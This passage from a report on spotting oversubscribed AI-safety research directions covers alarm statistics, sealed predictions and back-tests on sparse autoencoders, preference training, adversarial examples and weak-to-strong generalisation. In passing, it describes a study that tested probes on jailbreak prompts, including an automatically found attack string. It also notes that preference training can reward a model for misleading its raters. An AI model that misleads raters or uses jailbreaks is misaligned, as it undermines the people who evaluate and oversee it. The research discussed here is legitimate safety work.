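These thresholds control only the alarms caused by chance. A topic's share can also show a real rise when the topic doesn't have too many teams. A funder can't learn how often that happens from statistical theory, and has to compare past alarms with what happened next.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, made one of the few such comparisons for AI, using 80,814 papers accepted at five conferences from 2017 to 2025. They flagged a topic if it met four criteria:

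- It had first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- Its count had grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It had appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers a year.

The alarm criteria were set using data from 2017 to 2021, then applied to the 223 topics that had at least ten papers in 2022. An alarm counted as correct if the topic's annual number of papers at least tripled at some point in the next three years.

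| | Tripled | Did not triple |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 |

*Precision*, the fraction of alarms that were right, was 19 out of 71, or 27 per cent. That is twice the base rate of 13.5 per cent, the fraction of all topics that tripled. *Recall*, the fraction of real cases that raised an alarm, was 19 out of 30, or 63 per cent. The counts are small, so the 95 per cent intervals are wide, at about 18 to 38 per cent for precision and 46 to 78 per cent for recall. Khanbayov and Kurban stress that this is a single test on past data, and that the criteria may not work elsewhere.

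Interpretability was among the misses. Its count grew 4.4-fold, but it failed the first criterion because it was already in the data before 2020. An alignment funder should drop that criterion, because an old topic can become crowded as easily as a new one.

The test measured how much topics grew, and nobody judged whether any of the 30 topics that tripled had too many researchers. The five conferences accepted 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025, so a topic that kept the same share of papers would have grown 2.3-fold, and one that tripled would have increased its share by only about a third. Other work on early detection has a similar aim. For example, Salatino (2018), in *Early Detection of Research Trends*, tried to detect new topics before researchers had settled on names for them.

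### Why most alarms would be false

No published study gives error rates for alarms about oversubscription, but Khanbayov and Kurban's figures can illustrate how often one might be wrong. Their criteria flagged 63 per cent of the topics that tripled and 27 per cent (52 of 193) of those that did not. Suppose a funder's alarm flags oversubscribed directions and other directions at the same rates, and one direction in ten is oversubscribed. Among 100 directions, it would flag about six of the ten oversubscribed ones and 24 of the other 90, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

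The general formula is

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*),

where *b* is the fraction of directions that are oversubscribed, *r* is recall and *f* is the fraction of other directions that the alarm wrongly flags.

A funder can improve precision by waiting until two indicators agree. If their errors are independent, the chance that both wrongly flag a direction is 0.27 × 0.27, or about 7 per cent.

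| Alarm rule | Right alarms | False alarms | Precision | Oversubscribed directions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 6.3 | 24.2 | 21% | 3.7 |
| Two independent indicators | 4.0 | 6.5 | 38% | 6.0 |
| Two correlated indicators | 4.8 | 12.1 | 28% | 5.3 |
| Three independent indicators | 2.5 | 1.8 | 59% | 7.5 |

*Expected numbers among 100 directions, ten of them oversubscribed. In the correlated case, once the first indicator has flagged a direction, the second also flags it 75 per cent of the time if it is oversubscribed and 50 per cent of the time if it is not.*

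Requiring each extra indicator makes the alarms more reliable but misses more real cases. The correlated row is probably the most realistic, because most of the indicators respond to growth, whether or not a direction has too many teams. Correcting for pool size and using comparison directions reduce this correlation. It also helps to combine indicators from different kinds of data, such as a topic's share of applications and the share of its citations that come from unconnected teams.

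### Base rates and sealed predictions

*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) provides base rates for a much larger collection, the roughly 40 million records in the medical database PubMed. Gracia built a detector of emerging topics and has a financial interest in Loxyn, the company that sells the detector's lists. He does not publish its specification, and he developed the detector knowing how the past topics had turned out. Its reported success is therefore weak evidence, but some of his other results do not depend on it.

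A funder could copy Gracia's simple rule for judging a list of topics. For a list dated June 2020, a topic succeeds if it has at least 100 records in 2023 and at least three times as many as in 2019. It fails if its records have fallen by 30 per cent or more. Of all the topics he tracked, 1.4 per cent succeeded and 9.4 per cent failed. The failure rate was 3.6 per cent for lists dated 2017 and 15.8 per cent for those dated 2022, when COVID-19 research was distorting the counts. A funder should therefore estimate base rates from several years.

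He also tested some public methods by having each choose twenty topics a year for six years.

| Method | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.8 | 10.3 |
| Most records in the previous year | 0 | 5 |
| Fastest recent growth | 22 | 47 |
| Kleinberg's burst detection | 45 | 10 |

*Out of 120 choices.*

Picking the fastest-growing topics produced more than twice as many failures as successes. Small topics often jump by chance and then fall back, so growth rate alone is a poor alarm. Burst detection was much better at finding lasting growth, but it picked shrinking topics about as often as random selection did.

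Gracia then looked at the topics named in the most grants from each of eight funders, including NIH and the Wellcome Trust. Depending on the funder, between 21 and 36 per cent of these topics succeeded and between 10 and 22 per cent failed. Choosing at random from the same candidates would have given 22 per cent successes and 13 per cent failures, and he treats differences of less than about ten points as noise. The results depend partly on the detector, whose unpublished rules selected the candidates. Grants were matched to topics by exact name, so the study missed grants that described a topic in other words. The study found no clear sign that the topics a funder supports most often are more likely than others to collapse.

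The sealed prediction is the most useful idea for a funder. Before anyone can know the outcome, the forecaster writes a file that fixes the date, the candidates, the length of the list, the rule for judging it and the comparison with chance, then publishes the file's *fingerprint*, a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. Gracia has sealed six lists this way and will judge them in 2029 and 2030.

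Sealing prevents a funder from adjusting its method after seeing the results. In an earlier version of Gracia's test, the best combination of methods had 88 successes when the search was done with the scores in view, but 82 when it was done blind. He also found that one apparent improvement worked only because the test used data from after the prediction date.

### What to tell applicants

Applicants have reasons to use a programme's terms, but once they know how a funder measures crowding, they may have reasons to avoid those terms after an alarm. A team that trains sparse autoencoders could describe its work as studying "the geometry of representations", which would lower the topic's measured share without any change in the team's plans. The funder might then believe that its warning had worked. Applicants could also use a language model to reword a proposal until it no longer resembled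 similar projects' proposals. Staff can distort the figures too, for instance when a programme officer who favours a direction assigns its borderline proposals to another topic.

The funder should still publish its topic definitions, each topic's share after every round and what happens after an alarm. An applicant who learns that forty teams proposed the same experiment may then choose a different one, as the funder wants. The funder should present a rising share as a warning, because some researchers will otherwise take it as a recommendation. Khanbayov and Kurban, for example, advise researchers to choose topics that meet their four criteria. If many people followed that advice, the flagged topics would grow partly because they were flagged.

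It makes sense to keep the exact thresholds private, along with the embedding model, the list of vocabulary terms and which proposals get closer checks, but rejected applicants then can't tell whether the funder followed its own rules. As a compromise, the funder can seal the rules by publishing a fingerprint of them before the call opens, then release the rules themselves a round or two later, after replacing them. Sealed files should include random characters, as Gracia's do. Otherwise an applicant could calculate the fingerprints of many plausible thresholds and see which one matched.

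### Checking an alarm with a blind comparison

An alarm should lead to a direct test of whether the direction is oversubscribed. The funder takes the funded proposals that ranked just above the cut-off in the flagged direction and the best proposals it rejected in other directions. Experts then rate both groups without knowing which direction triggered the alarm, which proposals won funding or how earlier reviewers scored them. If the rejected proposals get higher ratings, the money would probably have done more good elsewhere.

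Reviewers also need to know what else the funder is supporting, because a proposal in a crowded direction can look as strong on its own as the first proposal in that direction did. Each proposal in both groups should come with a one-page summary of similar funded projects. Reviewers should then judge how much the field would learn from the proposed project that it is unlikely to learn from the funded ones.

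Reviewers can't be kept from knowing a proposal's subject, and specialists tend to value their own subject. Each proposal should therefore have at least one reviewer from its direction and one from outside both directions being compared. The funder should also include proposals from several unflagged directions, so that reviewers can't easily guess which direction was flagged.

The check can detect only large differences. With ten proposals in each group, and average ratings that typically vary by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, a gap of less than about 1.4 points could easily be due to chance. But three reviews of each of the twenty proposals would cost only $3,300, at the $55 per review that Ding and colleagues estimated for short proposals. Even at ten times that price, the check would cost less than a tenth of an average UK AISI alignment grant.

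Sometimes there will be no good rejected proposals in other directions, as staff at Coefficient Giving have found in several neglected areas. The funder should then compare the flagged proposals with saving the money for a later round or looking for a team to start the missing work.

The funder should occasionally run the same check on directions that have not triggered an alarm, because checking only those that have would identify false alarms but not missed cases of oversubscription. Over several years, the results would give the funder error rates for oversubscription to replace the borrowed error rates for growth.

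### The costs of a false alarm and a missed one

The earlier model can show how much is at stake. It has one popular problem and one neglected problem, and a team working on the neglected one has a 5 per cent chance of success.

| Situation | What the funder does | Change in problems solved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Right alarm: ten independent teams | Moves three to the neglected problem | +0.04 |
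| Right alarm: ten teams sharing a method that may not work | Moves six to the neglected problem | +0.20 |
| False alarm: a young direction whose teams help each other | Stops at three teams instead of five and moves the other two | −0.14 |

A funder who misses a real case loses the gain in the first or second row. That loss is much smaller than the loss from wrongly stopping a young direction if the teams are independent, but larger if they share a method. A funder should therefore take an alarm more seriously when near-duplicates are common.

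Moving money is worthwhile on average if

precision > loss from a false alarm / (gain from a right alarm + loss from a false alarm).

With these figures, precision has to exceed 78 per cent for independent teams and 41 per cent for a shared method. One indicator reaches 21 per cent, far below both levels, and two independent indicators reach only 38 per cent. The requirements are this strict because the false alarm in the table is a harmful one. Many false alarms will involve directions where another team would contribute about as much as it would elsewhere, so moving money away from them does little harm.

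The blind comparison can make up the shortfall in precision. Suppose it confirms 80 per cent of correct alarms and 10 per cent of false ones. Then 68 per cent of confirmed alarms would be correct with one indicator, and 83 per cent with two independent indicators.

If an alarm leads only to a check, its threshold can be low, because a false alarm costs a few thousand pounds, while another quarter's delay could commit several more grants to a crowded direction. In the CUSUM example, a threshold of ln 8 = 2.08 would have raised the alarm one round earlier and still guaranteed an average of at least two years before a false alarm. In its documentation, the software company SAS calls choosing thresholds by cost "economic design". If every crowded round draws more people into the next, the cost of delay compounds. For such cases, Halme and Koivunen describe a version of CUSUM that reacts sooner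 by adding a constant to each score.

After a confirmed alarm, the funder can first raise the standard for new projects in the direction and leave existing grants alone. If the alarm turns out to be wrong, the funder can restore the old standard in the next round, whereas a team that has lost its grant may already have disbanded.

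## How soon the indicators would have flagged past surges

A back-test runs an alarm rule on old data to see when it would have sounded. Four surges in AI safety research have enough public records to attempt a back-test: sparse autoencoders, preference optimisation, adversarial examples and weak-to-strong generalisation. Because all four are well known for the attention they attracted, they can show how early an alarm might come, but not how often alarms are right.

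### Rules for the test

The same rules apply to every case:

- The *start date* is the date of the paper or funding call that first drew many people in. Older work counts only towards the baseline.
- The *threshold* is 2.5-fold growth in a year, the figure Khanbayov and Kurban used. The latest twelve months must also contain at least 50 papers or posts, the minimum Silva set for a stable year, because growth from two papers to five means little.
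- The *reference date* is when people who fund or do the work first said in public, citing results, that it was getting too much effort or that more of it was unlikely to pay off.

A yearly count is complete only when the year ends, so an alarm based on 2025 papers is dated January 2026. The lead time is positive if the alarm comes before the reference date and negative if after.

The reference date is the weakest part of the test. No direction becomes oversubscribed on a particular day, and most busy directions have critics from the start. An analyst who already knows when an indicator flagged a surge can make the flag look early by using the date of a late criticism, or useless by using the date of an early one. People also tend to remember the critics who turned out to be right. The fate of the heart stem-cell papers is well known, for example, but few people remember the warnings about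 topics that went on to flourish. Fixing the type of event in advance limits the analyst's choice of date, although anyone who writes such a rule today already knows which events it will select.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers hoped that each part a sparse autoencoder finds, called a *dictionary entry*, would match one concept the model uses. Cunningham and colleagues found many entries that did in small language models, in a paper from September 2023, and Anthropic published a similar finding that October. The start date is therefore September 2023.

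The method spread quickly in 2024. In April, Anthropic (2024) estimated that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what models compute, had perhaps 50 full-time positions in total, 17 of them on its own team. In July, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large free collection of trained autoencoders, so smaller groups no longer had to train their own. For 2025, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Sparse Coding* puts the number of full-time staff on this one approach at 50 to 100. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that at least as many people soon worked on this one method as had worked in the whole field in early 2024.

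Open Philanthropy was the first large funder to show concern. In its February 2025 guide, it called the method a significant breakthrough but listed several faults that it thought incremental improvements might or might not resolve. It asked for proposals that tackled the most fundamental faults directly. It also said it would usually prefer substantially different techniques to small modifications, because it wanted to avoid "an overfocus on a small fraction of the research landscape". It did not say that crowding had already happened.

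In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, published on 26 March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, they should already make some simpler task easier. They chose the task of recognising harmful user requests, including those disguised with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards). They compared autoencoders with *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained directly on the model's internal activity. They trained on some jailbreaks and tested on others to see which method coped better with unfamiliar ones.

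The linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier that used a single dictionary entry could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 entries did well on familiar kinds of prompt but worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding information the task needed.

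Smith and colleagues said these results alone would not have changed their plans. They also relied on other teams' negative results on classification, steering models and making models forget information. Together, these findings led them to give fundamental work on autoencoders a lower priority, and to speculate that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested" in them. They still saw some use for the method, which had helped them find flaws in their own dataset, and they still wanted research into its limitations.

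This statement meets the test's definition of a reference date. It comes from people who did the work, cites results and says that the direction was getting too much effort. But some of the evidence behind it came from the same people. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders on several tasks where the autoencoders had first looked promising. Two of the paper's five researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, were also on the DeepMind team, so the two results are not independent. The researchers "really wanted SAEs to win", according to a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, but the gains kept disappearing when they looked for a strong baseline.

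Others, including agarriga in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, called the reaction an overcorrection. An early steering benchmark found that autoencoders did worse than simple methods such as prompting, but later papers reported that autoencoders could do well if researchers chose the right dictionary entries.

The research direction is still active in late 2026, and researchers still disagree about it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies and traced part of the disagreement to the choice of baseline. Some positive results on classification came from comparing autoencoders with a classifier that read only the last word or word fragment of a text. The autoencoders' advantage shrank when other researchers added baselines that used the whole text. In a benchmark on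 controlling which language a model answers in, a simple direction in the model's activity scored 84.5 and an autoencoder scored 42.3, but the two methods acted on different layers of the model, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three found only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. A funder who had measured gain per paper by reconstruction quality, a common score in this field, could have seen steady progress while the designs missed most of the features they were meant to find.

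### When the autoencoder alarm would have sounded

A funder that tracked interpretability as a whole would have received no useful warning. The yearly number of interpretability preprints grew 1.5-fold in 2023, 2.1-fold in 2024 and 2.6-fold in 2025, so the indicator would not have flagged the surge until January 2026, nine months after the reference date.

The results are similar for conference papers. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 13 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. Nobody could have made the full 2025 count before September, when NeurIPS, the last of the five conferences, announced its decisions. Even then, a reader would take the increase as encouragement, because Khanbayov and Kurban list the topic among those likely to keep growing and suggest it might reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027.

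Both series are slow because they cover a wide topic and papers take time to write. Forum posts appear sooner, and some cover sparse autoencoders alone. LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* is a dated list of posts that users have tagged with the subject, including at least 160 from 2023 to 2025.

| Quarter | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| April–June | 4 | 22 | 12 |
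| July–September | 6 | 38 | 6 |
| October–December | 9 | 23 | 6 |
| Whole year | 19 | 100 | 41 |

*Posts tagged "Sparse Autoencoders" on LessWrong.*

A comparison of calendar years would have flagged the surge in January 2025, when the count for 2024 turned out to be five times that for 2023. A twelve-month total updated every month would have flagged it by the end of June 2024, when the total was 54 posts, compared with 5 in the previous twelve months. This would have been nine months before the reference date.

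The 2.5-fold threshold had almost no effect on this result. The subject started with almost no posts, so its growth rate was very high from the beginning, and the indicator flagged it when the total passed the minimum of 50. With a minimum of 30 posts, the indicator would have flagged it in March 2024, and with a minimum of 100, in December. For a new direction, the funder mainly has to decide how many projects to allow before taking a closer look.

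The monthly count also benefits from hindsight. An analyst today knows that sparse autoencoders were the part of interpretability to watch. A funder with a fixed list of topics would have needed a separate code for them by early 2024, when they were one of several approaches. The forum's tagged list also wrongly includes a post on whether language models are conscious and repeats a few items, but removing these would delay the alarm by a month at most.

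The choice of reference date matters about as much as the choice of data. In August 2024, an academic who develops rival methods publicly called the field's rapid convergence on autoencoders premature. The rules exclude him because he was neither funding nor doing autoencoder research, but another analyst might reasonably have counted him.

| Possible reference date | Calendar-year count of posts | Monthly count of posts |
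|---|---|---|
| Outside critic, August 2024 | −5 months | +1 month |
| Open Philanthropy's guide, February 2025 | +1 month | +7 months |
| DeepMind's results, 26 March 2025 | +3 months | +9 months |

*Lead times for the same two alarms.*

The indicators would have given nine months' warning, but some of the work done in those months was useful. Posts from the second half of 2024 include SAEBench, a set of shared tests, and a study of how dictionary entries fail to separate related concepts. The evidence against autoencoders came from people who were still working on them, so a funder that closed the direction in June 2024 might have delayed the discovery that it was overrated. Funders would have done better to favour comparisons with simple baselines over new autoencoder designs.

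The posts also contain an early sign of near-duplication. Three new designs appeared within four days in July 2024. That December, two teams posted five days apart about "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which learn dictionaries of several sizes at once. Members of the two teams later published a paper together. One pair is not enough to raise an alarm, but a structured comparison of posts or proposals would have found it within days, long before either team's conference paper.

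Forum posts peaked in July 2024 and fell by 59 per cent in 2025, while conference papers on mechanistic interpretability almost quadrupled. The most likely explanation is that forum writers were the first to take up the method and to leave it, while academic researchers started later and needed longer to publish. A funder that relied on papers would have seen the fastest growth just as the early adopters were leaving.

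Philanthropic funding came after this surge. Few individual grants were labelled as interpretability, and Open Philanthropy's call opened seven months after posts peaked. Company money probably mattered much more. Anthropic hired ten people for its interpretability team in 2023, and free tools from DeepMind and others made it easier for newcomers to join.

DeepMind's results appeared on 26 March 2025, 20 days before Open Philanthropy's 15 April deadline for expressions of interest, so the call could still have affected what happened next. The foundation described the call as partly an experiment to learn about demand for funding. It presumably knows when each expression of interest arrived, so it could compare the share that proposed work on autoencoders before and after 26 March. A sharp drop would suggest that applicants respond quickly to public evidence of crowding, and that a funder's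 own warning might work too.

Some of the researchers moved to applying lightweight tools, such as probes, to concrete safety problems. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time staff worked this way in 2025. That is fewer than worked on sparse coding, which suggests that many people stayed with sparse coding for at least some months.

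### Preference optimisation

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that people prefer. The idea predates the surge by several years, and Christiano, Leike and others published an influential version in 2017. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. In May 2023, a team at Stanford introduced direct preference optimisation, which made training simpler and cheaper by removing the need for a separate model to predict people's ratings.

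The 2026 history of the field counted preprints that mentioned RLHF, reward models or preference optimisation. Its count starts in 2022, with 2021 as the baseline.

| Year | Papers | Growth | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25 | – | – |
| 2022 | 43 | 1.7-fold | No |
| 2023 | 275 | 6.4-fold | Yes |
| 2024 | 1,010 | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| 2025 | 1,777 | 1.8-fold | No |

In January 2024, the indicator would have flagged the surge in papers on preferences. Part of that growth came from the rise of language models in general. Khanbayov and Kurban's count of conference papers about language models almost tripled in 2023, from fewer than 340 to 944, but papers on preferences grew more than twice as fast. They also grew much faster than safety research, from a tenth as many papers as the safety series in 2022 to almost a third as many in 2023. A funder that tracked shares instead of counts would therefore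 have seen the surge too.

Preference optimisation then became a standard step in training commercial models, so a funder who had taken the alarm as a sign that the method was a passing fashion would have been badly wrong. But Khanbayov and Kurban wanted to predict which topics would triple, and by that standard the alarm was correct, because the topic grew more than sixfold in two years.

Neither standard shows whether the direction was oversubscribed, which depends on what the next project would have added. Even a very useful method can have far more people working on it than a charitable funder needs to support. By 2024, every company that sold a chatbot had a commercial reason to improve preference training. The 2025 annual review of the field estimated that more than 500 full-time staff were, in some sense, working to adjust models' behaviour by broadly similar methods. One more grant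 for a slightly better training formula would probably have changed little.

The case for continued funding is strongest for questions that companies have less reason to study, such as how the method fails. People can rate a wrong answer highly because it is persuasive, and training then rewards the model for misleading them. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work on this neglected problem within a very busy direction, and included it as a research area in its 2025 guide. The foundation wanted experiments in which human raters were actually mistaken, and ruled out projects that only showed that a learned model of their ratings could be exploited.

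The alarm was therefore probably correct for general work on preference training, at least by 2025, and incorrect for research on its failures. It would have been less clearly correct in January 2024, when direct preference optimisation was only eight months old. No funder or leading team made a public judgement that could serve as a reference date, so this case has no measurable lead time.

Grants did not cause the surge. The 2026 history lists no individual grant specifically for reward modelling, the older name for this line of work, although research under broader grants may have contributed. The timing suggests that ChatGPT's success and the cheaper training method drew people in, and companies paid for much of the work.

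### Adversarial examples

In December 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes to a picture too small for a person to see could make an image classifier mislabel it. Researchers spent the following years proposing defences and breaking them. Carlini's list of papers on such adversarial examples had passed 1,000 by November 2019, and then grew by roughly 2,200 a year until September 2025.

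These figures are running totals, so they do not show when yearly growth first passed 2.5-fold. The early surge must have happened before the end of 2019, because 1,000 papers had accumulated by then. An analyst could date it by sorting the list by year. The indicator would not flag the more recent figures, since Waseda's continuation of the list grew only about 1.3 times as fast in the year to September 2026.

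Researchers recognised problems with the defences early. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. They found that seven mainly hid the information attackers use to find harmful changes, without making the models much more robust, and broke six of those seven completely. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more published defences. Most of the teams that proposed these defences had tried to test them properly, but had not adapted their attacks well enough to the specific defence.

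Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr were more pessimistic about the field as a whole in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025). They argued that a decade of work had made slow progress even on toy problems, such as small changes to pictures, and that the field had moved on to language models, where the problems are less clearly defined. A researcher can check automatically whether a classifier has mistaken a cat for a dog, but people may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Attackers can also change a prompt in far more ways than they can change a picture in the image benchmarks, which allow only small pixel changes. They warned that another decade of work might fail to produce meaningful progress.

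An alarm in January 2018 would have come only weeks before the first version of the 2018 paper, but seven years before the 2025 paper. Under the rules, the reference date is February 2025, because the 2025 paper assessed what further research was likely to achieve. The 2018 paper showed that particular defences failed, and a reader could have concluded from it that the field needed more people to do the work properly.

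A funder could also have used gain per paper as an indicator. A rule that flagged oversubscription after one year without a new RobustBench record would have done so in January 2023, two years before the reference date but just before scores recovered.

Slow progress is also weak evidence that a direction has too many people, since it is just as likely when a hard problem has too few. Some of the field's work has also proved useful elsewhere. When Smith and colleagues tested whether probes could recognise disguised requests, one of their jailbreaks was a string of characters found by an automatic attack on language models. That attack descends from the earlier attacks on image classifiers. A measure of diffusion would have counted such uses in the direction's favour.

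The main American programme followed the first surge, so it can't have started the field's growth, though it may have helped to sustain it. DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) in February 2019 to develop defences that would work against many kinds of attack. By April 2020, when DARPA chose Intel and Georgia Tech to lead one of the teams, Carlini's list already had well over 1,000 papers. GARD still had a budget of about $10 million in the 2024 fiscal year.

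### Weak-to-strong generalisation

This case has the clearest start because OpenAI's Superalignment team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al.) on 14 December 2023, the same day a funding programme appeared. The paper studied how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, using a weak model in place of the people. A stronger model learned from the weak model's labels, some of which were wrong.

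The main score was the share of the gap between the two models that the stronger one recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

The student is the strong model trained on labels from the weak model, its supervisor, and the ceiling is the same strong model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor gets 60 per cent of questions right, the student 75 and the ceiling 90, the student has recovered half the gap between supervisor and ceiling. GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on standard language tasks with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 and training that also rewarded it for keeping its own confident answers. The approach worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

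OpenAI announced $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants at the same time, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. It listed weak-to-strong generalisation first among the topics and welcomed applicants new to alignment. Applications closed on 18 February 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, later reported that the programme had funded 50 of about 2,700 applications, for about $9.9 million in total. About half of the funded projects worked at least partly on weak-to-strong generalisation.

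Fewer than one application in fifty won a grant, compared with one in thirteen in UK AISI's Alignment Project. In both cases, the low rate reflects a shortage of money and does not measure crowding in a particular topic. OpenAI did not publish the topics of the 2,700 applications. If half of them concerned weak-to-strong generalisation, about 1,350 teams or individuals had responded to a direction that was nine weeks old. If a twentieth did, only 135 had responded, and reviewers chose their applications at a much higher rate than the others.

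OpenAI's staff could have spotted the surge in late February 2024 by counting the applications on each topic. No other case offered such an early signal, because the applications arrived before almost anyone outside the company had published on the topic. The growth rule could not have been applied, since there was no previous year to compare with. The funder's only option would have been to set a limit in advance, such as investigating any topic that drew more than a quarter of the applications.

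A second round would have come next, but OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, after its leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, had left. The direction does not seem to have become crowded afterwards. The 2025 annual review found four notable outputs on weak-to-strong generalisation that year, and more than forty on sparse coding. The review is selective and certainly missed some papers, but omissions alone are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. A large number of applications in the first round may therefore have reflected the money and OpenAI's reputation more than lasting interest in the topic.

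It is also unclear how much of the research the grants caused. The paper gave researchers an easily repeated experiment and a simple score, and would have led to follow-up work without any money. The grants may have attracted others who cared little about the paper. Because both came from the same organisation on the same day, their effects can't be separated by timing. A better test would compare what successful and narrowly rejected applicants published over the following two years, and OpenAI has the records to do this. No funder or leading team has publicly said that the topic had too many people, so there is no reference date for judging how early the indicators would have flagged the surge.

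### Lead times compared

Only sparse autoencoders have both a usable series of counts and a reference date. The growth rule does not apply to benchmark scores, so the reading for adversarial examples is based instead on one year without a new record.

| Case | Indicator | First alarm | Reference date | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Interpretability preprints, by year | January 2026 | 26 March 2025 | −9 months |
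| Sparse autoencoders | Conference papers on mechanistic interpretability, by year | September 2025 | 26 March 2025 | −6 months |
| Sparse autoencoders | LessWrong posts, by year | January 2025 | 26 March 2025 | +3 months |
| Sparse autoencoders | LessWrong posts, twelve-month total updated monthly | June 2024 | 26 March 2025 | +9 months |
| Sparse autoencoders | Share of applications | – | 26 March 2025 | – |
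| Preference optimisation | Preprints, by year | January 2024 | – | – |
| Adversarial examples | Papers, by year | – | February 2025 | – |
| Adversarial examples | Best RobustBench score | January 2023 | February 2025 | +25 months, but the score recovered in 2023 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Share of applications | – | – | – |

*A dash means that there is no published series or no event that meets the rules.*
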